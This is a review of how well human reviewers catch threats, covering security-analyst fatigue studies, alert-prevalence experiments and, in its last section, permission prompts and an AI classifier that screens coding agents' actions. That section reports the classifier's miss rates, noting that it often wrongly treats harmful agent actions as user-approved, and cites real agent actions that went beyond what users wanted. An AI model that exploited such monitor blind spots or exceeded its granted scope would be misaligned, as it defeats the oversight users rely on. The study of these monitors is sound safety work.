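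Paul and Dykstra, in *Understanding Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations*, a longer account of the NSA research, state that workload also rose over the course of an operation. The COSS form collects workload ratings only at the end, so the form alone can show a rise in fatigue and frustration but not in workload. A SOC could still borrow the method with just a few questions at the start and end of a shift. It would probably meet some resistance, since NSA operators doubted the survey's value until the first results led to policy changes. After that, two sites competed informally to sign up the most participants.

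### Burnout and decision fatigue

Burnout inventories measure exhaustion that builds up over a long period. The Copenhagen Burnout Inventory has 19 questions in three groups, on personal, work-related and client-related burnout. Each answer scores 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and an average of 50 or more within a group counts as high burnout.

In *Human Performance in Security Operations*, Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn surveyed 19 people with security operations duties about burnout, recruiting them through a conference for security chiefs. Eighteen were security chiefs and one was a manager, so the sample included no triage analysts. Every question was optional, and many went unanswered. The paper reports personal and work-related burnout in 31–36% of all participants, but in 85–87% of those who answered enough questions to be scored. Thimmaraju and colleagues want to compare such scores with SOC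 performance figures, but had no access to any. Without that comparison, a high score is a good reason to worry about the staff but can't be used to estimate how many attacks they miss.

*MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of ways to measure human factors in cybersecurity, lists only one questionnaire for decision fatigue, the general-purpose Decision Fatigue Scale. People rate nine statements about the past 24 hours, each from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), for a total score of 0 to 27. Its developers based the scale on the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, and first tested it on people making decisions for critically ill patients.

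Hur and Hickman (2024), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Decision Fatigue Scale among Korean Registered Nurses*, tested a Korean translation of the scale on 211 nurses. Answers to the nine items were consistent with each other (Cronbach's α = 0.88). Nurses who planned to leave their jobs within six months averaged 13.4, compared with 11.6 for the rest. Scores also correlated at 0.65 with compassion fatigue, the exhaustion that comes from caring for suffering people. Hur and Hickman expected this and treat it as evidence for the scale, but it could also mean that the scale partly measures general exhaustion. The study did not examine the nurses' decisions.

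Nobody appears to have validated this scale, or any other measure of decision fatigue, for SOC analysts. To do so, researchers would have to show that an analyst's score predicts errors in later decisions, after allowing for lost sleep, time on shift and the difficulty of the cases. Because the effect itself is in dispute, a high score is best read as an analyst's report of feeling worn out by decisions.

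### Signs in the body and in behaviour

Sensors can monitor a person throughout a shift without interrupting the work. In one simulation of a cyber operator's job, 20 people wore an eye tracker during four 40-minute watches. Their ability to detect signals changed significantly over time, as did their blink frequency and duration, percentage of eye closure and pupil size. Eye tracking might give early warning of a vigilance decrement. But any two measures that drift over 40 minutes will be correlated, and a useful sensor would have to predict when a particular person is about to miss a signal.

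*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites laboratory work that identified workload with over 90% accuracy by combining signals from eye trackers and sensors worn on the body. Kuo and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed on which signals are most reliable.

Even a sensor with 90% accuracy could produce many false warnings if overload is uncommon, as accurate intrusion detectors do when attacks are rare. Suppose analysts are overloaded 10% of the time, and the sensor correctly flags 90% of those periods but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. Half of its warnings would then be false, adding to the unreliable alarms the SOC already has.

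Software can also look for signs of fatigue in how people work. *Will Break for Productivity* (2017) proposes that people with cognitive depletion, or mental exhaustion, take longer over routine decisions, look for more information than usual and stop responding to alerts. The paper suggests measuring how long people take over a familiar form or how long they look at an alert. But it also suggests that severe depletion can make people impatient and cause them to rush. If fatigue first lengthens decisions and then shortens them, an analyst whose times return to normal could be recovering or becoming more fatigued.

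*Cognitive Depletion in the Wild* (2017) looked for signs of depletion in a laboratory analyst who was identifying compounds in chemical samples. In the last 40 minutes of the session, her eyes rested longer on each point. She said afterwards that the samples had all been about equally complex, so the researchers inferred that depletion was slowing her decisions. That interpretation is reasonable but rests on one person in one session. Separating fatigue from difficulty would be much harder in a SOC, where an alert can take anywhere from a minute to an hour.

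### Estimating load from the surroundings

Conklin and colleagues propose estimating load without measuring the person. In their example, a sailor on a submarine runs the combat control system and also watches a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand devices. An AI system investigates network anomalies and produces reasoning traces, step-by-step justifications that the sailor is supposed to review. The submarine already records what else is going on, and simple rules would turn those records into a load estimate.

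| Record | High load | Medium load | Low load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies and self-defence | Torpedo in the water, man overboard, weapon powered | | |
| Depth | Periscope depth, or travelling on the surface | Surfaced to communicate, or in dock | Deep |
| Other vessels being tracked | More than 15 | 5 to 15 | Fewer than 5, or all far away |
| The submarine's own manoeuvres | 3 or more in the past hour | | |

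The system combines this load estimate with the risk of each trace to choose one of four actions. It can handle the trace automatically and log it, show the sailor only the riskiest step, ask for a full review, or send the case to a team on shore when communications allow. As load rises, a trace must be riskier to reach the sailor. The system also estimates exposure to attack, based on whether outside connections are open, and as exposure rises, less risky traces reach the sailor.

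This gives less work to people with less attention to spare, which a queue sorted only by risk does not do. But it also makes it possible to miss an attack in a new way, because the system hides more cases when the crew is busiest. Conklin and colleagues therefore require the system to keep every hidden trace for audit and to send the sailor some cases for review regardless. They also leave the volume of non-cyber alerts out of the load rules, partly because an attacker might influence such signals. Yet elsewhere they list alert volume among the inputs to their estimate of the sailor's capacity. If an attacker could flood the display and thereby make the system show the sailor less, the safeguard would help the attacker.

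No test results support any of this. Conklin and colleagues call the link between surroundings and review performance a hypothesis, and say the rules need to be calibrated against recorded data. A SOC might try similar inputs, such as the number of major incidents in progress or colleagues off sick, but it would first have to show that analysts miss more when those numbers are high.

### Counts from the queue

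SOCs already measure their own output, and managers tend to rely on these measures, but each of the common ones can improve while oversight gets worse.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per analyst-hour | Alerts decided ÷ hours worked | Rises when analysts look less closely |
| Queue age | Time since the oldest unopened alert arrived | Falls when someone closes old alerts in bulk |
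| Share uninvestigated | Alerts without a decision ÷ all alerts | Falls when analysts close alerts unread |
| Time to respond | Average time from alert to response | Leaves out attacks that nobody noticed |

Leaving missed incidents out of the average response time can change it considerably. Suppose a team responds to eight simple incidents in 20 minutes each and two difficult ones in two hours each, for an average of 40 minutes. If it had missed the difficult ones, its average would have been 20 minutes.

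Ndichu and colleagues propose a measure for AI-assisted work called net investigation velocity. It divides the time an investigation takes by hand by the total time with AI, which includes waiting for the system, verifying its output, switching between tools and finishing what remains. A result above 1 means the AI saves time. For example, an investigation that takes 20 minutes by hand might take 15 with AI: 1 waiting, 8 verifying, 2 switching tools and 4 finishing the work. The velocity is then 20 ÷ 15, or 1.3. An analyst who skips verification raises it to 20 ÷ 7, or 2.9. The measure is useful for revealing overlooked time spent working with the AI, but a manager who sets targets for it will reward automation bias.

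Some vendors give output figures names that suggest they measure more. Andrea Fortuna's *Measuring the breaking point* (2025) describes a "SOC Burnout Index" from the security company Intezer. The index is the number of hours a team spends on triage above a set limit, divided by that limit. In the example, eight analysts who each have six hours of triage a day over 20 working days have a limit of 960 hours a month. Intezer reports that one team's index fell from 92.1% to 0% after it adopted the company's product. With a limit of 960 hours, 92.1% would mean about 1,844 hours of triage, or 11.5 hours per analyst every working day. That would be too much work, but the index doesn't measure burnout, and a burned-out team that stayed within its limit would score zero.

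Written notes offer a closer view of the work because they concern what an analyst did with a case. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) uses the completeness of investigations and the depth of written reports as signs of whether analysts stay thorough. But experienced analysts may write less because they know what matters, and an AI assistant can write a long, complete report on an alert that nobody examined.

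Outside researchers can do little to improve on these figures, because the data they need is rarely public. Ndichu and colleagues found no public dataset that combines real alerts, analysts' verdicts, the time each decision took and what the analyst looked up. They also warn that tired analysts may produce wrong verdicts. If a SOC scores later work against those verdicts, it will count repeated mistakes as correct.

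### Tests with known answers

To measure a catch rate, a SOC needs cases whose answers it knows. Experts could recheck a sample of closed alerts, but they would find few missed attacks. In the earlier example of 1,009 daily alerts, the stricter analyst closed about 980, of which 4 or 5 were real attacks. A random sample of 100 closed alerts would contain less than half a missed attack on average.

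*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* describes a more direct test, in which researchers showed 12 employees real alarms from their own SOC. The participants correctly judged whether an alarm was a real problem in 83% of cases, but could hardly ever justify their answer correctly. A team could therefore score well on verdicts while relying on habits that will fail when an attack looks unfamiliar. Knowing they were in a study may also have kept the participants more alert than a tired analyst would be at 4 a.m.

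Planting attacks in the normal flow of work avoids this problem. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) takes the idea from LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, which injects artificial signals to check whether its detection process finds them. The software stores recordings of network traffic from the different stages of an attack. It combines these into a complete attack and changes the addresses to match the organisation's network. It then plays the result into the SOC's sensors, which raise alerts as they would for real traffic. Afterwards, the software compares the analysts' reports with the attack's known addresses and methods.

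To test the approach, Rosso and colleagues had 124 master's students act as tier 1 analysts, in 63 groups, using a university's SOC equipment and recorded background traffic. Each group had 50 minutes, and the researchers planted two attacks. The first imitated Mirai, malicious software that takes over poorly protected devices, and set off several high-priority alerts. The second exploited a flaw in the Exim mail server and set off one.

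Thirty-two groups worked with the default detection rules. The other 31 received fewer alerts because the researchers had switched off 2,753 of the 19,731 active rules. The disabled rules covered activity the university did not care about, such as the use of chat software, and neither attack triggered them. All the groups therefore had the same evidence of the attacks, but the groups with the default rules had to find it among more irrelevant alerts.

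| Result | Default rules | Quieter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that reported the Mirai attack | 10 of 32 (31%) | 12 of 31 (39%) |
| Groups that reported the Exim attack | 9 of 32 (28%) | 17 of 31 (55%) |
| Reports that matched a planted attack | 19 of 73 (26%) | 29 of 89 (33%) |

The difference for Mirai could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). For Exim it was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but this was one of several comparisons, so the evidence is moderate. Extra noise would plausibly do more to hide an attack with a single alert. Groups with the quieter rules also filed slightly more reports that matched neither attack, about 1.9 per group compared with 1.7, so they may have been a little more willing to report things as well as better at finding the attacks.

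Once a group had found an attack, the quieter rules made no significant difference to how well it worked out what the attacker had done. Rosso and colleagues had predicted this result, and it supports their claim that the method can be used to identify which part of the work a change affects. However, the scoring was fairly crude, because a group got credit for finding an attack if it named the right attacker and victim addresses, whether or not it understood what had happened.

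The students also knew that at least one attack was coming and could earn credit towards their exam for finding it. Analysts on an ordinary shift don't expect an attack, so they might miss more, although they have far more training. Fifty minutes is also too short to show how analysts perform in the tenth hour of a shift. The experiment is better evidence that planting attacks works as a measuring method than of any particular catch rate.

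### Choosing a measure

Of these measures, only tests with known answers measure the quality of oversight directly, and they need to count false reports as well as catches. The TLX, the Samn-Perelli scale and burnout inventories measure effort and strain, while queue figures measure throughput. Sensors and environmental estimates might eventually predict when quality will fall, but someone would first have to compare them with catch rates from real SOC work. Ratings and queue figures are still worth collecting because the catch rate alone does not show why it fell.

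A SOC could combine these measures by planting attacks at random times and recording the queue length, the hour of the shift and the analyst's fatigue rating for each one. It could then check under which conditions analysts miss the most attacks, which would help identify the kind of attention failure responsible.

Measuring a catch rate this way requires many planted attacks. A team that plants two a week for six months and catches 42 of 52 has a measured catch rate of 81%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 89%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75%, it would need about 250 planted attacks under each condition. Each one takes up analysts' time, and analysts who see too many will start to expect them, which makes the test easier than their normal work. A single SOC can probably detect a collapse in its oversight this way, but to detect a gradual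 decline it would have to pool results with other SOCs or test for years.

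## Laboratory experiments on alert review

Researchers can plant hundreds of attacks in a laboratory experiment and change one feature of the work at a time, whereas a security operations center (SOC) can plant only a few a week before its analysts start to expect them. Researchers have mostly tested whether people are more likely to miss an attack when real attacks are rare, and the results seem to conflict. Several experiments found that people are, but one that let participants triage intrusion alarms at their own pace found no clear effect.

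### Watching a stream of traffic

Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, tested 24 volunteers at a US Air Force laboratory. The participants watched lists of network addresses, each with a port number that identifies the service in use. At fixed intervals a new entry appeared at the top of each list and the oldest dropped off the bottom. If a new entry exactly matched one already in its list, the participant had three seconds to press the space bar. After 15 minutes of training with spoken feedback, they did the task for 40 minutes without feedback.

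The display updated either 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of updates contained a match. This gave four groups of six people. The table shows the percentage of matches they caught.

| Pace and share of matches | Minutes 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | Whole watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 20% | 96 | 92 | 89 | 80 | 89 |
| Slow, 5% | 88 | 96 | 96 | 75 | 89 |
| Fast, 20% | 77 | 78 | 77 | 78 | 77 |
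| Fast, 5% | 60 | 60 | 58 | 44 | 56 |
| All groups | 80 | 81 | 80 | 69 | 78 |

Pace had the largest effect. People caught 88.8% of matches at the slow pace and 66.5% at the fast one. The fast pace was also more demanding, with a mean raw TLX workload score of 59.6 compared with 47.6 at the slow pace. Rare matches were harder to catch than common ones, but only at the fast pace. At the slow pace, people caught 89% of both. This interaction between pace and rarity was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), which is unsurprising with six people in each group.

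The vigilance decrement appeared only in the last ten minutes, when the average detection rate fell from about 80% to 69%. The fall was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but based on small numbers. In the slow group with rare matches, each person had only four matches to find in ten minutes, so when the rate dropped from 96% to 75%, six people together caught 18 of 24 matches instead of 23. The fast group with common matches did not decline. Sawyer and colleagues suggest 30-minute shifts for this kind of work, but one experiment this small is weak support for that recommendation.

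The task also differed from triage. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that software could find these matches, and say they meant the task to represent a new attack that has no detection rule yet. But comparing digits takes sustained attention and very little judgment, whereas an analyst has to decide what an event means.

Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, found only three simulations of this type, all belonging to the US Air Force, and considered them outdated. They built a more realistic one with three monitors, described in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (2023). On the left monitor, participants look for flickering icons that signal a break-in. In the centre they rate the severity of alerts from memory, and on the right they watch bar charts for alert counts that cross a threshold.

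Twenty-five network defence analysts each completed two one-hour sessions. In one session the difficulty stayed at its maximum, and in the other it rose steadily from minimum to maximum. On average, performance improved over the hour when difficulty was constant and declined when it rose. In each session, 24 of the 25 analysts followed the average pattern.

The improvement was probably due to practice, and it shows that an hour of hard monitoring doesn't always produce a vigilance decrement. The decline is weak evidence of a decrement, because the work became harder every minute and even a fresh analyst would have done worse by the end. Guidetti and colleagues present the task as a valid test of vigilance, although they also write that rising performance would count against its validity. The task may be more useful as a test of divided attention, since it records a miss when someone keeps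 working at one screen while a signal waits on another.

### Rare attacks and learned expectations

People tend to catch a smaller share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested for this effect in a simulated clerical job. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 20%, 5% or 1% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy followed a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. On such a curve, each halving of the share of attacks lowers accuracy by about the same amount.

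At 1%, however, each participant received only three attacks, so missing one lowered that person's catch rate by 33 percentage points. Three attack rates are also too few to establish the shape of a curve, and a logarithmic decline can't continue indefinitely because it would eventually predict a catch rate below zero. The experiment is good evidence that rarity affects catch rates in email work, but its curve is not a reliable basis for predicting what happens in a SOC where one alert in several thousand is real.

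As automation stops more attacks, the person reviewing the rest becomes more likely to miss them. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". The reviewer's catch rate falls, but the company may still suffer fewer successful attacks. Suppose 100 attacks a year reach a reviewer, who catches 90. If a new filter stops 95 of the 100 and the reviewer catches only 3 of the other 5, the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, but the number of successful attacks falls from 10 to 2.

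An attacker could also deliberately reduce the share of alerts that come from real attacks. Sawyer and colleagues describe a "prevalence denial attack", which floods a network with events that trigger its detectors but that analysts can easily recognise as harmless. Analysts would then catch a smaller share of the real attacks, with no compensating benefit to the company, because the number of real attacks stays the same.

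Other email experiments give less consistent results. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that a heavy email load and a low rate of phishing could both influence how people classified messages. But their participants were overconfident and detected phishing at close to chance level throughout, so a heavy load had little room to reduce their accuracy. In another experiment, people with a high workload spent less time on each email but did not click on more phishing links.

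Rare threats may be harder to detect partly because people have more trouble learning to recognize them. Dutt, Ahn and colleagues, in *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, gave 38 people ten training rounds of 25 network events, with a new event every four seconds. Participants ticked the events they considered threats and could revise their answers until the round ended. An event was a threat if someone outside the company had started it and it had set off an alert. The researchers did not reveal this rule, so participants had to work it out from their total scores after each round.

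Twenty participants trained on rounds in which 3 of the 25 events were threats, and the other 18 trained on rounds in which 13 of the 25 were threats. Everyone then completed a final round with 8 threats. In that round, the group that had trained with frequent threats caught 81% of the threats, compared with 37% for the group that had trained with rare ones. The first group also wrongly ticked 8% of harmless events, compared with 4% for the second, but this difference was not statistically significant.

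In signal detection theory, these averages correspond to a d' of about 2.3 and a criterion of about 0.3 after frequent threats, and a d' of about 1.4 and a criterion of about 1.0 after rare ones. The people who had seen few threats therefore demanded more evidence and were worse at telling threats from harmless events. Their written explanations suggest that this was because they often relied on the word "malicious" in an event's description, an unreliable clue, and paid less attention to whether there was an alert.

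The payment scheme may have contributed. During training, participants earned one cent for each correct answer and lost one for each mistake. Someone in the rare-threat group who ticked nothing would have made 19 cents a round out of a possible 25, while someone who did the same in the other group would have lost a cent. The rare-threat group therefore had much less reason to look for the rule. SOC analysts face a similar problem, because closing an alert is nearly always correct.

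Dutt and colleagues recommend training analysts with a high share of threats. Almost a third of the events in their final round were threats, so it does not show whether this advice holds in a real SOC, where threats are rarer. They used a computer model, not human participants, to estimate the results if only 4% of events were threats. In the model, the group trained on frequent threats kept its advantage.

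A similar problem arises in physical security. Slides titled *Characterizing Human Performance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2021) describe analysts developing a "no threat" bias when most alarms are false. They also note that someone who received alarms only for actual attacks might never see an alarm. The slides acknowledge shortcomings in the second underlying experiment, so they add only modest support.

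### Judging alarms without a time limit

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, used a task closer to the work of a tier 1 analyst. They recruited 52 volunteers through a university's computing mailing lists, its IT security office and two security courses. Each simulated alarm reported logins to one account from two cities in less time than it would take to travel between them. The screen also showed the numbers of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider, and the likelihood that the user had a virtual private network, which can make a person appear to be in another country.

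A written playbook explained how to interpret these details. Participants then chose whether to escalate each of 50 alarms, with no time limit and no feedback. One group received 25 true alarms and 25 false ones. The other received 7 true alarms and 43 false ones, so 86% of its alarms were false. The researchers excluded one person who failed an attention check, leaving 51 participants.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
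|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Precision (share of escalated alarms that were true) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Share of all alarms judged correctly | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant (p < 0.001 for each), but the differences in catch rate (p = 0.098) and TLX scores were not. Layman and Roden conclude that reducing false alarms to 50% would make analysts considerably more accurate.

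The fall in precision is poor evidence for that conclusion, because precision depends on the mix of alarms as well as on the person judging them. Suppose a reviewer escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. With 25 of each, the reviewer escalates 20 true alarms and 5 false ones, for a precision of 0.80. With 7 true and 43 false, the same reviewer escalates an average of 5.6 true alarms and 8.6 false ones, for a precision of 0.39. Most of the fall would therefore have happened even if both groups had judged alarms the same way.

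Participants in the two groups seem to have judged false alarms similarly. The average scores imply that they wrongly escalated about 28% of false alarms in the balanced group and 23% in the other. Lower precision still burdens the tier 2 analysts who receive the escalations, but here it came mainly from the detector, not from worse judgment by the participants.

The experiment also does not show that false alarms leave the catch rate unchanged. The mean catch rate was 78% in the balanced group and 69% in the other, although the medians were almost equal. There were only seven true alarms, so each miss lowered a participant's catch rate by 14 percentage points. A nine-point loss would matter a great deal in a SOC, but an experiment this size could easily fail to distinguish it from chance.

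Participants also had little reason to limit escalations. One person in the group with more false alarms reported escalating many doubtful cases "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Doing so carried no penalty in the experiment, but in a SOC it would take up the time of a colleague, who might complain.

The extra time is harder to interpret. Participants spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alarm when most were false and 15.6 seconds when half were false. Layman and Roden discuss two possible explanations. Participants may have checked more carefully because they distrusted the detector, or they may have seen too few true alarms to learn what one looked like. False alarms may also take longer to judge than true ones, but the analysis did not time them separately.

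Some of the alarms in *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) were poor test questions. The paper checked how well each alarm distinguished strong participants from weak ones. At least one alarm was misleading, because weaker participants answered it correctly more often than stronger ones. By the paper's criteria, seven alarms were too hard in the balanced group and two in the other. These flaws make small differences between the groups even less trustworthy.

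### Why the results seem to conflict

| Experiment | Share of real threats | Work | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawyer and colleagues | 20% or 5% | 40 minutes at a fixed pace | 83% or 72% |
| Sawyer and Hancock | 20%, 5% or 1% | 300 emails | Lowest at 1% |
| Dutt and colleagues | 52% or 12% in training, then 32% | 11 rounds, with a new event every 4 seconds | 81% or 37% in the last round |
| Layman and Roden | 50% or 14% | 50 alarms at the participant's own pace | 78% or 69%, not significant |

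Layman and Roden attribute the difference between their result and Sawyer and Hancock's to how rare the threats were. True alarms made up 14% of the alarms in their harder condition, whereas Sawyer and Hancock's email experiment found its clearest effect at 1%. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Dutt and colleagues found a large difference after training with 12% threats.

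Pace probably matters too. In the Air Force experiment, rare matches were no harder to catch than common ones when the display moved slowly. Participants in the alarm experiment could work as slowly as they liked, and those with more false alarms spent 37% longer on each one. The extra time may have kept their catch rate from falling.

An analyst with a full queue often can't take extra time on each alert. Someone who is busy 83% of the time and then needs 37% longer for each alert has more work than time to do it, and has to speed up again or leave alerts unopened. A false alarm rate that does little harm in a self-paced experiment could therefore lower the catch rate in a SOC.

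The length of the task may also have contributed. The Air Force participants held steady for 30 minutes, and the slowest person in the alarm experiment finished in 31. If attention to alarms starts to fail after a similar time, almost everyone had finished before it could. This explanation is less certain than the one based on pace, because Guidetti and colleagues observed improvement over a full hour.

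The instructions also differed. Layman and Roden's participants had a playbook, while Dutt and colleagues' participants had to learn what counted as a threat, which is much harder with few examples. Clear guidance might therefore prevent some of the drop in performance when threats are rare. Researchers could test these explanations by giving people the same alarms with threats at several levels of rarity, with and without a time limit and a playbook.

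### Experiments with working analysts

Few experiments on alert review use people who do it for a living. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* includes a review of 257 documents that found 55 peer-reviewed papers with user studies. Only 14 of those papers stated that all their participants were SOC professionals.

In the paper's own experiment, 12 SOC employees reviewed six cases covering more than 30,000 logged events. The cases included a scheduled vulnerability scan, an unstable wireless connection and an infected file that security software had already isolated. Participants usually reached the right verdict but struggled to justify it, and only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who would explain a case correctly. Some participants complained of missing information, although they had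 all the tools they needed to find it.

In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) asked five tier 1 analysts at a commercial SOC to think aloud as they investigated alerts. All five were interns with about three months' experience. Each analyst completed four sessions of 20 alerts, and the researchers planted one attack in each session by replaying network traffic. Across the 400 investigations, the analysts often relied on assumptions without checking all the relevant evidence.

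The analysts worked in a laboratory, away from the live queue, so their incomplete checking may reflect how inexperienced analysts normally work rather than overload. Thinking aloud also slows people down and may change how they reason. Attacks accounted for 11% of the alerts in the experiment, far more than these analysts would see on an ordinary shift.

Neither experiment varied the workload, so they can't show how much load contributes to mistakes. The same is true of a larger study by the security company Dropzone, in which 148 people investigated two escalated alerts, some by hand and some with AI. Two alerts are unlikely to tire anyone, and comparing manual with AI-assisted work measures the effect of the tool, not of a long queue. Cloud Security Alliance and Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t* nevertheless discuss the results in terms of analyst fatigue.

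Practical obstacles help explain the shortage of laboratory experiments on alert review. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes testing 25 people from a university and 15 practitioners under high alert volume, but leaves the experiment to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

### Beyond the first hour

A student in a one-hour session sees each kind of alert for the first time, and a short training phase cannot reproduce the long history of harmless alerts that leads to alert fatigue.

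Experiments are also much shorter than real shifts. Active-duty cyber defenders worked about 10.5 hours a day and 51 hours a week, with very few breaks, according to research cited in a review by Guidetti and colleagues. Guidetti and colleagues suggest that a 40-minute experiment might even have been a welcome rest for these workers. Such short sessions can't show what happens late in a night shift, or whether a weekend is long enough to recover.

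An experiment would take very long if attacks were as rare as they are in practice. If one alert in 1,000 is real and a participant spends 21.4 seconds on each alert, as in the alarm experiment, the participant would need about six hours on average to encounter one real alert and about 42 hours to encounter seven. Researchers who want precise results from one-hour sessions therefore have to make attacks far more common than they really are.

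It isn't clear whether using students as participants makes oversight look better or worse than it is. Students know that they are being tested and that some alarms are probably real, which should keep them alert. But they don't know the network as an analyst does, and earlier research cited by Layman and Roden found that this knowledge matters more than general expertise for accurate decisions. Layman and Roden argue that their participants may resemble front-line analysts, since many SOCs give triage to novices. That argument is reasonable for analysts in their first few weeks. Analysts with several years' experience have learned many of the network's harmless oddities but have also had far more practice at closing alerts, and those who coped badly may already have left.

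## Approving AI agents' actions and reviewing AI-written code

Software developers have taken a much larger test with known answers than any SOC analyst has. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published an experiment in which 1,053 people each faced one dangerous request from an agent among many ordinary ones. About one in seven refused it. Anthropic cited the result to justify changing the default, and an automated classifier now makes most of the decisions that Claude Code users previously made.

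### From permission prompts to auto mode

A coding agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, software on the developer's computer carries it out, and the model reads the result and proposes the next one. An approval prompt, which Anthropic calls a permission prompt, pauses the loop before the software carries out the action. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode has to ask before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

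The developer can approve the action once, refuse it, or answer "Yes, don't ask again". For file edits, that last answer expires at the end of the session, but for a shell command Anthropic lists it as permanent within the project folder, so one hurried click can remove a check for months. Developers can also write allow-rules, which approve whole groups of commands in advance, or start in a bypass mode that skips nearly all prompts. In plan mode, the agent investigates, writes out what it intends to change, and waits for the developer to approve the plan as a whole or send it back.

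Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode instead of Manual mode. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the developer. Later versions of Claude Code made auto mode the default on every plan, with some exceptions, such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-data rules. People who had already chosen another default could keep it.

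Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the steps. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because the developer can inspect and undo them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first stage allows or blocks the action, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a slower second stage reasons through it and decides. The agent receives the reason for any block and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program goes back to asking the developer.

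Anthropic's figures from March show what each stage contributes.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced needless blocks from about one action in 12 to one in 250, but it also let more harmful actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history. Independent critics accept that people tire of prompts but point out that such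 classifiers still miss harmful actions. In a blog post on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asked for more outside confirmation of Anthropic's results.

### One dangerous command per session

For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, on code that was not their own. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

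Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the tester or the classifier were enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the testers raises the rate by only 0.6 percentage points. If each session had 50 prompts, the testers would have answered more than 52,000 prompts to stop six commands that the classifier let through.

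The testers' and classifier's mistakes also overlapped. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have refused about 16 if the two had missed commands independently. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise, which weakens the case for a second reviewer, who helps most by making different mistakes from the first. However, Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, and a few difficult ones could account for the whole overlap.

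Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. For comparison, Claude Code users refuse 3% of all permission prompts, and someone who refused prompts at random at that rate would block 3% of the dangerous ones.

### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

Testers lose nothing by approving the deletion of a stranger's files in a test environment, and people hired to do a coding task have a reason to keep working without interruption. Some testers may have read the command, decided it could do no real harm there, and approved it. That would fit how developers describe their own habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant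 a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

Other features of the experiment should have helped the testers. They knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas harmful requests in real work often look like sensible next steps. But having nothing to lose probably affected the testers more. A developer with access to a production database may well do better than 13.6%, though the experiment does not show how much better.

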